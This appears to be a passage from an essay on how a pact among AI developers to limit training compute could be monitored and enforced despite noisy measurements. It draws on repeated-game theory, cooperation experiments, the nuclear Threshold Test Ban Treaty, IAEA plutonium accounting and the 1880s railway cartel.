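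Experiments give partial support to the theory. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, had people play a repeated production game and varied how long they had to wait before changing their output. When price information was noisy, being able to react quickly no longer helped the players collude.

### How people cooperate under noise

The cost formula assumes that the parties calculate well and choose the best available line. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, tested how closely people match that assumption. Pairs of students at Ohio State University played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each student earned 25 points if both cooperated and 16 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 28 and the other earned 15. The game had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, which has the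 same effect as valuing the next round 0.9 times as much as the current one.

The students saw a number with random error in it instead of each other's choices. The number averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had, and 16 if neither had. The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that they achieved, next to the largest share that symmetric strategies could achieve in theory.

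| Typical error in the signal | Theoretical maximum | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85% |
| 1.4 | 95% | 77% |
| 5.7 | 49% | 70% |
| 14.1 | 0% | 47% |
| No signal at all | 0% | 27% |

Cooperation declined steadily with more noise, as the theory predicts. With experience, students cooperated more in the three versions where the theory allows cooperation and less in the others. In the first round of the last match, 85 percent cooperated in those three versions and 41 percent in the others.

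The students did worse than the theoretical maximum when the signal was good and better when it was poor. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that occasional mistakes could explain both, because a mistake usually means cheating when the best strategy is to cooperate and cooperating when it is to cheat. The 47 percent in the noisiest version is only weak evidence that very noisy signals can support a pact. Students who met a new partner every round, and so had no future together, achieved 42 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

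In most versions, the rule that best described the students' choices was to cooperate if the latest signal was above some threshold and cheat if it was below. They therefore returned to cooperation as soon as the signal improved, whereas the theory's best strategy punishes forever. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) reports a later experiment in which people were more lenient when monitoring was noisy than when it was perfect, which reduced the damage from noise.

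These results make it more plausible that companies could follow a simple alarm line. But the students knew the exact distribution of the errors and every payoff. Members of an AI pact would have to estimate both, and each would prefer estimates that favoured itself.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, prohibited underground nuclear weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. The two countries argued for years over this limit, and one side could measure yields only roughly. The Arms Control Association's account of the negotiations, *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, describes the pressure to finish before a summit that month. The American delegation expected its government to choose a limit between 100 and 200 kilotons, and the Soviet delegation avoided stating a preference. How to monitor the limit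 was a separate question on the agenda.

Each country was to judge the other's tests from afar by their seismic waves. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper, divides this into three steps: detecting an event, establishing that it was a nuclear explosion, and estimating its yield. At 150 kilotons the first two are easy, but the third was "remarkably contentious".

The negotiators did allow for errors by the country carrying out a test. It can't predict the exact yield of a new weapon, so a test planned for just under 150 kilotons might exceed the limit by accident. According to the encyclopedia article *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, though either side could ask for consultations. This understanding did not set a seismic reading at which a country monitoring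 the other's tests could conclude that a breach had occurred.

Critics thought the limit was unverifiable. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reported their argument that yield estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so a legal test of 150 kilotons could occasionally look like one of 300. If errors are equally likely in either direction, half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will appear to exceed the limit. After ten such tests, the chance that at least one appears to exceed it is 99.9 percent, so anyone who used the legal limit as the alarm line would almost certainly accuse a country that obeyed it.

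The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a "likely violation" over several tests. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that such accusations were wrong because the yield estimates didn't properly account for geological differences between the American and Soviet test sites. The same explosion can produce stronger seismic waves in one kind of rock than another, so a formula that works for Nevada can overestimate the yield of a Soviet test.

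This is the shared error from the earlier example, repeated in every reading. Averaging many tests reduces random errors but leaves this one in place, so observers become more confident in a figure that is too high. If every compute estimate in the example of A were 50 percent too high, the estimates would cross a line at twice the cap in 34 percent of honest quarters instead of 16 percent, and waiting more quarters would not lower that rate.

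The overall pattern of Soviet tests was more informative than the largest single reading, because a country that routinely exceeded the limit would produce more high readings than measurement error could explain. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress, cited extensive statistical studies of this pattern, which found the Soviet tests consistent with compliance.

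Even a good statistical analysis doesn't determine how a government should react. A technical report, *Decision framework for evaluating compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, therefore separated technical findings from policy judgements. Under its framework, decision-makers would consider the uncertainty in the data, how the Soviet Union might cheat, and how much each kind of cheating would matter. The uncertainty corresponds roughly to the error rates in the formula, and the importance of the cheating to the gain g. Officials looking at the same seismogram could disagree about where to set the alarm line because they disagreed about the military value of a 200-kiloton test.

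The limit stayed in place despite the dispute. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), both governments had announced in 1976 that they would observe it while the treaty awaited ratification. But they didn't ratify the treaty until they had found a better way to measure yields. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, reported that remote seismic estimates were not accurate enough for effective verification and that the United States had turned to CORRTEX, which measures how quickly the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the explosion. To use this method, the testing country has to let the other side's experts and equipment onto its test site.

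New negotiations began in November 1987. The two countries then tried out the measurements at each other's sites in the Joint Verification Experiments. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the success of these experiments with making ratification possible. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September. Van der Vink and Paine describe the vote as the end of a debate that had lasted nearly a decade. The treaty entered into force on 11 December, more than sixteen years after it was signed.

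The United States and the Soviet Union kept the limit at 150 kilotons and reduced the error in measuring tests. In the compute example, halving the error on the logarithmic scale would cut the loss from a line at twice the cap from 0.28 to 0.03 a quarter, and the response needed would fall from 2.0 to 1.3. No line does as well with the original estimates. Reducing the error requires access, which the two governments granted only after years of accusations. The members of an AI pact could agree to calibrate their estimates at the start, for example by having each company run a training job of known size while outsiders try to measure it.

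Better measurement settled the dispute over the size of large explosions, but suspicion moved to small ones that Russia might not have declared. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) quotes a 2020 US State Department report that accused Russia of conducting nuclear experiments with some yield. The report raised concerns about Russia's treaty duty to notify the United States of tests, but conceded that the United States did not know how many such experiments Russia had conducted in 2019, if any.

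### Material that inspectors can't account for

Nuclear inspectors deal with measurement error routinely. At a plant that handles plutonium, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares the amount that should be present with the amount that the operator and inspectors measure:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for.

The result is almost never exactly zero, because scales and chemical analyses are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes and equipment. A positive figure doesn't mean someone has stolen plutonium. Inspectors compare it with the expected error, usually setting the alarm threshold so that the false alarm rate is 5 percent or less. When the figure exceeds the threshold, they check the records, repeat measurements and look for material left in the equipment. They also use seals and cameras, whose errors have different causes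 from those of the scales.

The difficulty is greatest at large plants. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the annual balance has a typical error of 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one nuclear weapon. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the alarm line is at 132 kilograms. If someone removes 8 kilograms, the chance of an alarm rises only from 5 to 6 percent, so the alarm would be worthless as a trigger for punishment.

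If inspectors closed the balance every month and the error stayed at 1 percent of the smaller monthly flow, their chance of catching the removal of 8 kilograms in a single month would rise to 33 percent. But an honest plant would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year. A thief who took the 8 kilograms in twelve equal monthly portions would have only about a 6 percent chance of being caught in any given month. Inspectors therefore have to look for slow losses over many periods as well as sudden ones.

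Compute accounting, the effort to explain every chip-hour in a company's logs, would similarly leave some hours unexplained, because chips fail, jobs crash, and engineers forget to label experiments. If 1 percent of the hours on a million chips were unexplained, the gap would equal 10,000 chips working full time. An agreement could set one alarm line for the unexplained share each month and another for the running total over a year, and treat crossing either as a reason to inspect before anyone starts a response.

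A follow-up inspection can provide a second sign of a breach. Suppose the first alarm line is set at twice the compute cap, where it catches 72 percent of breaches but also flags 16 percent of honest quarters. If an inspection then clears 95 percent of the honest companies flagged and confirms 80 percent of the breaches, the combined false alarm rate is 0.8 percent and the detection rate is 58 percent. The average loss from false alarms would fall from 0.28 to about 0.01 a quarter, not counting the cost of the inspections. A low first line is then practical, provided the inspector doesn't rely on the estimates that raised the alarm.

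### Signs of a badly set line

The members can't observe the false alarm rate or the detection rate directly, but the record of readings can reveal a mistake in either.

- Readings cluster just below the line. Random errors would spread them smoothly, so a cluster suggests that companies are adjusting their conduct or their figures to stay under it.
- Several companies cross the line in the same quarter. They may all be cheating, but a shared cause, such as a new type of chip that the estimates don't handle correctly, is worth ruling out first.
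- Alarms are far more frequent than the members expected. If the false alarm rate is really 5 percent a quarter, an honest pact has only a 1.4 percent chance of two or more alarms in its first year. Either someone is cheating or the errors are larger than the members assumed.
- Members keep excusing alarms. If they ignore half of them at random, both error rates halve, and the response has to be twice as harsh to deter the same breach.
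- A calibration test fails. If a company runs a job at three times the cap by arrangement and the estimates put it below the cap, the line may be catching far fewer cheats than the members believe.

A long period without alarms is harder to interpret. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, a pact whose members all comply has a 36 percent chance of no alarms in five years. There could also be no alarms because every member has learned to cheat while staying below the line.

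## Choosing the response and its length

In a pact that deters cheating, nearly every alarm is false, but the members still have to respond to each one. They need a response harsh enough to deter a breach that does as little other damage as possible. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows how a cartel can respond for a fixed time and then return to cooperating.

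### Racing for a fixed time

In the model, each firm secretly chooses its output and sees only the market price, which also depends on demand. The firms hold back output until the price falls below an agreed trigger price. Then, for a fixed number of periods, they produce as much as they would without a cartel, whatever the price, before holding back again. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes such a price war more likely. The cartel holds if this added risk offsets the extra profit.

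No firm cheats under this rule, so weak demand starts every price war, and all the firms know it. They go through with the price war anyway, because a firm gains nothing by limiting its output while the others produce freely. If low prices didn't trigger price wars, overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it.

Economists had often taken repeated price collapses as evidence that a cartel was failing, but in this model the collapses keep the cartel going. Outsiders could misread an AI pact in the same way if its members raced for six months after an alarm. The members could reduce the confusion by publishing in advance how long the response will last.

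The example of A and B shows how long the response needs to be. Suppose the trigger has a false alarm rate of 5 percent and a detection rate of 50 percent a quarter. When it fires, both developers race for T quarters and then pace again. If the pact is worth V to each developer and racing forever is worth 10, the response costs each of them

L = (1 − 0.9^T) × (V − 10).

False alarms lower the value of the pact from 30 to 30 − 0.45 × L. Combining the two equations gives

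V = 10 + 20 / (1 + 0.45 × (1 − 0.9^T)).

By the formula used for the alarm line, L has to be at least 2.5 to deter cheating.

| Length of the response | Loss to each developer when the trigger fires | Value of the pact if both comply | Does it deter cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.9 | 29.1 | No |
| Two quarters | 3.5 | 28.4 | Yes |
| One year | 6.0 | 27.3 | Yes |
| Two years | 9.1 | 25.9 | Yes |
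| Forever | 13.8 | 23.8 | Yes |

One quarter of racing is too short to deter cheating, so the pact cannot achieve the 29.1 in the first row. Two quarters are enough, and racing for longer only increases the loss from each false alarm. Racing forever would destroy more than a fifth of the value of perfect cooperation, because a false alarm would end an honest pact after five years on average.

How long the response must last depends heavily on the detection rate. If the trigger caught only 25 percent of breaches, the response would have to last a year, and at 15 percent, more than three years. The members can also shorten the response by reducing the temptation to cheat. In Green and Porter's model, the most profitable cartel doesn't restrict output as tightly as a monopolist would, because a looser limit allows shorter or rarer price wars. An AI pact could similarly permit slightly faster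 development than its members would ideally like.

If the members can also move the alarm line, theory favours a high line and a harsh response. In the compute example, a line at eight times the cap would call for a response of about three years of racing, but the members would spend less time racing overall than with a line at four times the cap and a two-quarter response. The economist David Pearce makes the general point in a 1992 passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010).

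That advice suits a cartel better than an AI pact. A cartel can return to high prices after a three-year price war, but in Gan's scenario developers at full speed pass through the whole dangerous period in 18 months, so by the end of a three-year punishment the pact might have no dangerous development left to slow.

Even short races triggered by false alarms add danger. If each response lasts two quarters, developers who all comply with the pact would still spend about 9 percent of their time racing. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a catastrophe occurs in 1 percent of quarters under pacing and 5 percent under racing. The chance of a catastrophe within ten years would then be 33 percent with uninterrupted pacing and 42 percent with the false alarms. The developers' payoffs include their own share of this danger but not the public's, so a response that is best for them can still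 be too dangerous for everyone else.

### The railway cartel of the 1880s

Green and Porter thought their model fitted the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The cartel, which was legal at the time, set official rates and gave each railway a share of the traffic. Economists have records of its rates and shipments for each of the 328 weeks from January 1880 to April 1886. The official rate averaged about 25 cents per 100 pounds of grain but ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents.

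Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, rejected the explanation that changes in demand and cost alone caused these movements, in favour of one in which the railways switched between cooperation and price wars. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, Porter's estimates put price wars at about 28 percent of weeks. The figure is 25 percent in the data that Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) reproduce in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, and 38 percent based on reports of cheating in the *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune*. For 1885, the press reports imply only 12 weeks without a price war, while Porter's estimates imply 26.

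A cartel that kept collapsing and restarting would also alternate between high and low prices, so the switches alone don't show that the railways followed a trigger rule. The theory predicts more specifically that price wars are unbroken periods that follow unexpectedly weak demand. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) tested this by estimating what made a price war more likely to begin.

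According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, Ellison tested four possible warning signs based on the individual railways' traffic. Three were measures of whether one railway had an unusually large share, which might mean it was secretly undercutting the others, and the fourth was a measure of whether one had an unusually small share. He found little evidence that any of them started price wars. The evidence was stronger for unexpected changes in demand, and Ellison concluded that the estimates gave "some support" to Green and Porter. Mariuzzo and Walsh later used grain prices to measure these unexpected changes directly and also found that price wars followed them.

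The economists Porter and Ellison disagree about how well the railway cartel worked between price wars. On a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (monopoly pricing), the lecture slides give Porter's estimate for the peaceful weeks as 0.336, assuming that price wars were fully competitive. A few rivals would achieve roughly that with no agreement, so his estimate implies that the threat of price wars helped the railways fairly little. Ellison's estimate of 0.85 is close to monopoly and implies that the threat helped them a great deal.

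The price cuts also have other explanations. The working paper *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* found that the cartel lowered its rates as spring approached, when the Great Lakes would reopen and ships would again compete for the grain. New railways entering the business also mattered. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) attributes the cuts to debt. It compares the heavily indebted railways with a cartel of express delivery companies, all of them creditors, that had no breakdowns in the same period. A company that urgently needs cash gives less weight to future cooperation, and a heavily indebted AI developer might do the same.

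The record is fairly good evidence that rivals can fight for a limited time and then cooperate again, even repeatedly, but weaker evidence that they did so by following a rule. The railways also risked only money in their price wars.

### Leniency and forgiveness

Laboratory experiments can show how people respond when they know a bad signal may be a mistake. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer sometimes reversed their choices, one time in eight or one in sixteen depending on the version. Each player saw the other's final move but not the intended one. The game had a one-in-eight chance of ending after each round.

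People cooperated much more in the versions where cooperation can last in theory. In those versions, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning that players didn't retaliate against a first defection. Many of these strategies were also forgiving, meaning that players punished for a while and then tried to cooperate again.

In *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner (2012) studied a different response, in which group members could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Groups of three decided over 50 rounds whether to contribute to a common project. In the noisy version, a real contribution had a 10 percent chance of appearing as a refusal. When members could see one another's choices accurately, stronger punishments raised the group's net earnings. With noise, ordinary punishments left people worse off than no punishment, and severe ones left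 them about as well off as no punishment.

A moderate punishment can therefore be the worst choice, because it hurts innocent people without deterring enough cheating. The one-quarter response in the example fails for the same reason. But the people in this experiment punished whomever they liked, whereas a pact would specify when and how much its members may punish.

A pact can respond to a first alarm with only a warning and still deter cheating, but the warning must last long enough. Suppose that a second alarm during the warning leads to permanent racing. If the warning expires after one clean quarter, a developer with a clean record would lose at most 0.9 from an alarm, far below the 2.5 needed to deter it, so it would cheat whenever its record was clean. If the warning lasts five quarters, the developer would lose 2.7, which is enough to deter cheating.

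With that longer warning, the pact is worth 28.8 to each developer, slightly more than with two quarters of racing after every alarm. An honest pact would last 27 years on average, compared with five years if the first alarm started permanent racing. This result is sensitive to errors in the estimates. If the false alarm rate were 15 percent instead of 5, the honest pact would last less than five years even with the warning.

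### Responses short of racing

Developers can do other things to a member that breaks its promise. The table compares five of them.

| Response | Does it hurt the breaker? | Would the others carry it out? | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the breach | A little, through customers, staff and regulators | Yes, because it costs them almost nothing | Small |
| Inspect more closely | Somewhat, through disruption and leaked secrets | Yes, because they learn more | Lowers it |
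| Forfeit a deposit | Yes, if the deposit is large enough | Yes, if an outside holder pays it out automatically | None directly |
| Cut off shared research or reduce the compute allowance | Yes, if the breaker depends on them | Yes, because they keep an advantage | Lowers it if the breaker obeys |
| Resume racing | Yes, along with everyone else | Only if racing is better for them than waiting | Raises it |

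Publicizing a violation is a weak penalty because the audience may not disapprove. Investors, for example, could welcome the news that a company had secretly pulled ahead. A false accusation is also hard to withdraw, so publication can harm an honest company more than one might expect.

Closer inspection is the only response on the list that makes the next breach easier to detect, but it is a mild penalty. If A loses 0.5 a quarter from the extra leaks, as in the earlier example of inspections, it would lose 1.7 over a year. The inspections would have to continue for seven quarters for A's loss to reach the 2.5 needed to deter a breach.

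A deposit is money that each member places with an independent holder before the pact begins. In the example, it would have to be worth at least 2.5, or most of what a developer gets from a quarter of pacing. The members could make it smaller by combining it with inspection. A year of closer inspection and a deposit of 0.8 would together lower A's payoff by 2.5 without anyone having to race. In a real pact, the members would find the amount hard to set because they would have to put a price on a lead in AI.

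Reducing the compute allowance of a company that breaks the agreement slows its development, which was the agreement's purpose. But a company that secretly exceeded its original limit can do the same with a lower one. The lower limit is more reliable when the company rents its chips and the cloud provider can switch them off. Withholding shared research hurts a company only if it can't easily produce the same research itself.

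Racing harms the innocent members and the public as well as the breaker. So would other responses that relax safety, such as invoking the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a rival's release. The members could reserve racing for a member that refuses the milder penalty. Measurement error can't produce a refusal, and no company expels its inspectors or withholds its deposit by accident, so this last step would cause few false alarms. Accepting a penalty of 2.5 would leave A with more than 26, whereas refusing it and racing would leave A with at most 13.

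The size of the penalty can also depend on the evidence. Green and Porter mention that firms could set the length of a price war by how far the price had fallen below the trigger. In a pact, a reading just over the alarm line might lead to a month of closer inspection, and a reading far above it to the loss of the whole deposit. Scaling the penalty this way makes the exact position of the line matter less.

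### Letting the others gain

In Green and Porter's model, firms can change only their output, so a price war hurts all of them, and they couldn't punish a suspect alone even if they had one. If the signal points to one member, a pact can instead use the transfers from *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, which deter cheating as effectively as a loss for everyone.

Suppose A and B each have their own reading, with the error rates used above.

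| Response to an alarm about one developer | Value of the pact to each |
|---|---|
| Both race for two quarters | 27.1 |
| The suspect paces for one quarter while the other may race | 29.1 |
| The suspect pays the other 2.5 | 30 |

Under the second rule, the suspect gets 0 instead of 3 for one quarter, which is enough to deter a breach. The other developer gets 4 instead of 3, so the response reduces their combined payoff by 2 rather than about 6.5. A suspect would accept the bad quarter because refusing would end the pact. The third rule causes no combined loss, since each developer pays and receives the same amount on average.

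A rule based on the whole industry's electricity use couldn't support such transfers, because it wouldn't identify which company was at fault. In a real pact, transfers would also give each company a reason to want its rivals found guilty, so a neutral party would have to decide guilt. Payments between competitors based on how much each produced resemble the lysine cartel's arrangement closely enough that the members would probably need legal permission.

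### Whether the members would go through with it

A threat to resume racing deters a rival only if the rival believes it. Gan works out when a country that has discovered a breach would restart development. In his example, restarting recovers the country's half of the control over the technology. That half is worth 2, and the country has a 60 percent chance of surviving to enjoy it, so the expected gain is 1.2. The country restarts because this exceeds the loss of 0.8, which combines 0.6 in extra development costs with 0.2 for the higher risk of losing everything else it values.

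Waiting would be better than restarting if the chance of catastrophe with both countries advancing were above 53 percent instead of 40, or if the country valued survival at more than 3 instead of 1. A rival that knew this could break the agreement without fear of a response. The countries that most fear the technology, and so have the strongest reason to want a pact, are therefore also the least believable when they threaten to race.

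In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh give a partly reassuring answer for firms. A firm's threat to race forever isn't credible either when the hazard is high, but a firm that pauses alone can then rely to some extent on its rival's own wish to avoid disaster.

Members who can talk to each other can also agree to cancel a punishment. After an alarm in the example, A and B both know that it is probably false, and each would gain 3.5 by agreeing to skip the two quarters of racing. Green and Porter explain why the firms need the price war, but not why they wouldn't meet and call it off just this once. If members expected to cancel the punishment every time, alarms wouldn't deter anyone.

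Transfers solve much of this problem. A developer that is due a payment of 2.5 does not want to forgive it, so the two developers will not agree to cancel the response. An outside holder of deposits can also make the payment automatically, without a vote by the members. If the response is mutual racing instead, the members can at best make cancellation slow and public.

In a larger pact, each member may want the others to do the punishing. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this problem in a race where a developer can punish a partner that broke a promise to work safely. The punishment slows the partner but can also slow the punisher. One strategy in the model is to promise, behave safely and leave the punishing to others. The paper also considers punishment by an outside institution, which removes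 that temptation because the institution isn't in the race.

States, unlike companies, can threaten to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Fudenberg and Koh note that Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) and the AI Futures Project have outlined how this threat might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. An attack would directly hurt the country that broke the agreement, and the attacker wouldn't need to speed up its own AI, so the race would slow down. The main objection is that the victim might retaliate and start a conflict between nuclear powers, though limited cyber sabotage is less likely to escalate than bombing. Both countries would also have a reason to disperse and hide their data centres, which would make inspection harder. The attacker also couldn't undo the damage if the alarm was false, and with a false alarm rate of 5 percent a quarter, a country that complied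 for ten years would have an 87 percent chance of triggering at least one false alarm. A state could demand much better evidence before attacking, but if it waited for near certainty, it would deter only the most visible breaches.

### Penalties that keep companies out

A harsher penalty deters more cheating but makes the pact less attractive to honest companies. If A loses F whenever the trigger fires and nobody else receives it, the pact is worth 30 − 0.45 × F to A. Staying out and racing is worth 10, so A will join as long as F is below 44. The penalty has to be at least 2.5 to deter cheating, so a wide range of penalties would meet both conditions.

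The range of workable penalties narrows quickly as measurement gets worse. With a false alarm rate of 25 percent, the penalty has to be between 4.4 and 8.9. Suppose the members believed the rate was 5 percent and chose a penalty of 10 to be safe. If the rate were really 25 percent, the pact would be worth only 7.5 to an honest member, and A would be better off outside. So a company that doubts the others' estimate of the false alarm rate may refuse to join, even if it does not intend to cheat.

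Paying forfeited deposits to the other members lowers the average cost, but not by the same amount for every member. A developer with unusual chips or scattered data centres might trigger more false alarms than its rivals and so pay more often than it received. It would need a higher alarm threshold, or an independent inspection before it lost any money.

Han and colleagues would punish only developers that have made a promise. In their model, safe development is slower and more expensive, and the winner of the race loses everything if its shortcuts cause a disaster. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent, each developer is drawn to unsafe work even though safe work would be better for all. Below 33 percent, unsafe work is better for everyone, and punishing it is harmful.

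A regulator that doesn't know the risk can't tell which case it faces. Han and colleagues find that voluntary promises, with penalties for breaking them, avoid much of the harm of punishing everyone and produce more safe behaviour in the middle range than punishment alone. In their model, refusing to promise has a downside, because a developer willing to promise works unsafely if its partner refuses. The players copy whichever strategies have done well instead of calculating, so the result shows which habits would spread among many developers and is less informative about five companies negotiating a contract.

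### Ending the exchange of research

A pact can also give its members a benefit and withdraw it after a breach. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, analyses a bargain between a leader and a laggard in a technology race. The laggard gives up one dangerous line of research, and in exchange the leader shares its discoveries in other areas. The leader stops sharing if the laggard breaks its promise, and the laggard goes back to racing if the leader stops sharing first.

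Stafford and Trager argue that neither a lump sum nor instalments would work as payment to the laggard. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take it and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, it will eventually be so far ahead that the laggard is no longer a threat, and it will then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it won't agree. Sharing research instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its word.

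The bargain depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. When the reward for finishing first is high and smaller advances are also valuable, the gap can be neither too large nor too small. A distant laggard can't force the leader to make a deal. When smaller advances are worth little, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. The bargain doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly.

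Stafford and Trager compare it with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive assistance with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. They acknowledge that alliances also explain this, and that some critics think the civilian assistance spread weapons technology. Similarly, an AI method shared for a harmless purpose may also make a dangerous model cheaper to train.

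AI developers would first have to define what the leader owes. Stafford and Trager suggest the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Either rule would be easier to check than a promise to share "important" results, although a leader could still hide a discovery it wasn't using in a product. The laggard would receive methods the leader had already tested, which could spare it some of the leader's mistakes.

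Withholding research is a much safer response to a false alarm than racing, because the leader can resume sharing once the matter is settled and neither side has to speed up in the meantime. It is less useful against a company that broke the agreement after receiving the research it needed, since the leader can't take knowledge back. It also works only if the research is shared privately with members. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish safety research for everyone, so nobody could withhold that research from a single company.

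The bargain seems better suited to a pact between the leading developers and companies or countries some distance behind them than to one among the leaders. The leaders overtake one another so often that a developer has little reason to give up a line of research in exchange for a rival's results. A pact among them would probably have to rely more on deposits and closer inspection.

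## Confirming a breach and naming the company

Before a deposit changes hands or anyone resumes racing, the members have to agree that a breach occurred and who committed it. The calculations so far assumed that A and B see the same reading, a public signal. But a developer also learns things its rivals don't, for example by hearing from a supplier about a large chip order or hiring an engineer who knows what a competitor was training. Such a private signal can convince the developer that has it, but the others can't see it.

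### When A and B see different things

Suppose A and B each privately estimate the other's compute, and the pact requires them to race for two quarters after an alarm. Both pace in the first quarter, but A's estimate of B's compute is too high and crosses the alarm line.

| Quarter | A | B | What they conclude | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paces | Paces | A wrongly concludes that B cheated; B sees nothing unusual | 3 | 3 |
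| 2 | Races in response | Paces | B sees A racing for no apparent reason and concludes that A cheated | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | Races in response | Races in response | A thinks the response is going as planned | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Paces again | Races in response | A sees B still racing and concludes that B cheated again | 0 | 4 |

Both developers followed the rule, but each now believes the other broke it. A starts a new response in the fifth quarter. If each always notices when the other races, quarters 2 to 4 repeat indefinitely, and each developer averages about 1.7 a quarter instead of 3. If both had seen A's first reading, they would have raced together for two quarters and gone back to pacing in the fourth.

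A higher detection rate makes this spiral last longer, because each response is more likely to provoke another. Waiting for two alarms in a row before responding would help A more. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, A would then be misled in only 1 of 400 pairs of quarters. But with a detection rate of 50 percent, A would respond in only 25 percent of the cases where B raced for two quarters.

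People seem to learn this kind of patience on their own. In the 2019 experiment by Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, some players saw their partner's choices exactly, some saw noisy signals that their partner also saw, and some saw noisy signals that their partner did not see. Expected payoffs were the same in all three versions. Players sustained cooperation in each, helped in the noisy versions by the leniency noted earlier. A pact can therefore survive private signals, although a developer that fears losing its lead permanently may be less willing to overlook a first alarm.

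### Getting everyone to know the same thing

The other members can punish a cheat together only when it is common knowledge who cheated, meaning everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Berwanger and Ramanujam (2017), in *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring*, treat this as a precondition for strategies in which players cooperate until someone cheats. If member B phones member C about a suspicious chip order, member D still doesn't know what B and C know, and might mistake their response for a breach.

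One remedy is for all members to announce their private readings at the same time. In 1998, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, and separately Olivier Compte, proved that announcements can let patient players cooperate even when every reading is private, as long as the readings are informative enough.

It is difficult to get members to announce alarms honestly. If an alarm made A and B both race for two quarters, the member that announced it would also lose 3.5, so it would prefer to keep quiet. If an alarm instead made the suspect pay the accuser 2.5, the accuser would have a reason to announce one every quarter.

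A pact can avoid both problems by making each member's payoff independent of its own announcement. Suppose the members are A, B and C. If B reports an alarm about A, A pays C, and if C reports one, A pays B. B then gains nothing by inventing or hiding an alarm. But B and C could agree to accuse A every quarter and each collect a payment. The theorems don't rule out this collusion because they only cover players who lie on their own.

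In Compte's model, players save up their signals and announce them only at long intervals, which makes better use of noisy evidence. Parties to an AI pact could save up signals only for as long as the response window allows.

A closely related problem arises when companies promise to tell one another about cyberattacks. Each wants to hear about the others' attacks and hide its own. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) gives an example in which a company gains G from each other company that discloses and loses L by disclosing. With N companies, everyone is better off under full disclosure than under none if (N − 1) × G is greater than L, but each company still avoids losing L by staying silent. With five companies and a loss of 1, full disclosure makes everyone better off once G exceeds 0.25.

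Naghizadeh and Liu show that a shared rating of each company's honesty can sustain disclosure if the companies are patient enough. Without a rater, a platform where the companies announce their beliefs about one another can do the same. These results prove that some workable scheme exists, but not that real companies are patient enough to use it.

For an AI pact, a shared monitor is the simpler choice, because members respond to one finding instead of comparing several. But they will still have private signals. If an engineer tells B that A is cheating just after the monitor has cleared A, B may believe the engineer over the monitor. The pact should let B submit its evidence to the monitor in confidence, and should treat any response B starts on its own as a breach.

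### Checking reports against each other

Members can also test one another's reports without a monitor if honest reports tend to match. Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna (2016) studied firms that can secretly cut their prices and see only their own sales. When the firms charge the same price, their sales rise and fall together. A firm that cuts its price sells more, but can no longer tell from its own sales how its rival is doing. If both have to report whether their sales were high or low, a firm that has cut its price has trouble matching its rival's report.

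Suppose the announcements match in 90 percent of quarters when both firms are honest and in 60 percent when one cheats. A trigger based on mismatches then has a false alarm rate of 10 percent and a detection rate of 40 percent. In the example of A and B, each developer would lose 0.33 a quarter to false alarms, three times as much as under a trigger with a 5 percent false alarm rate and a 50 percent detection rate.

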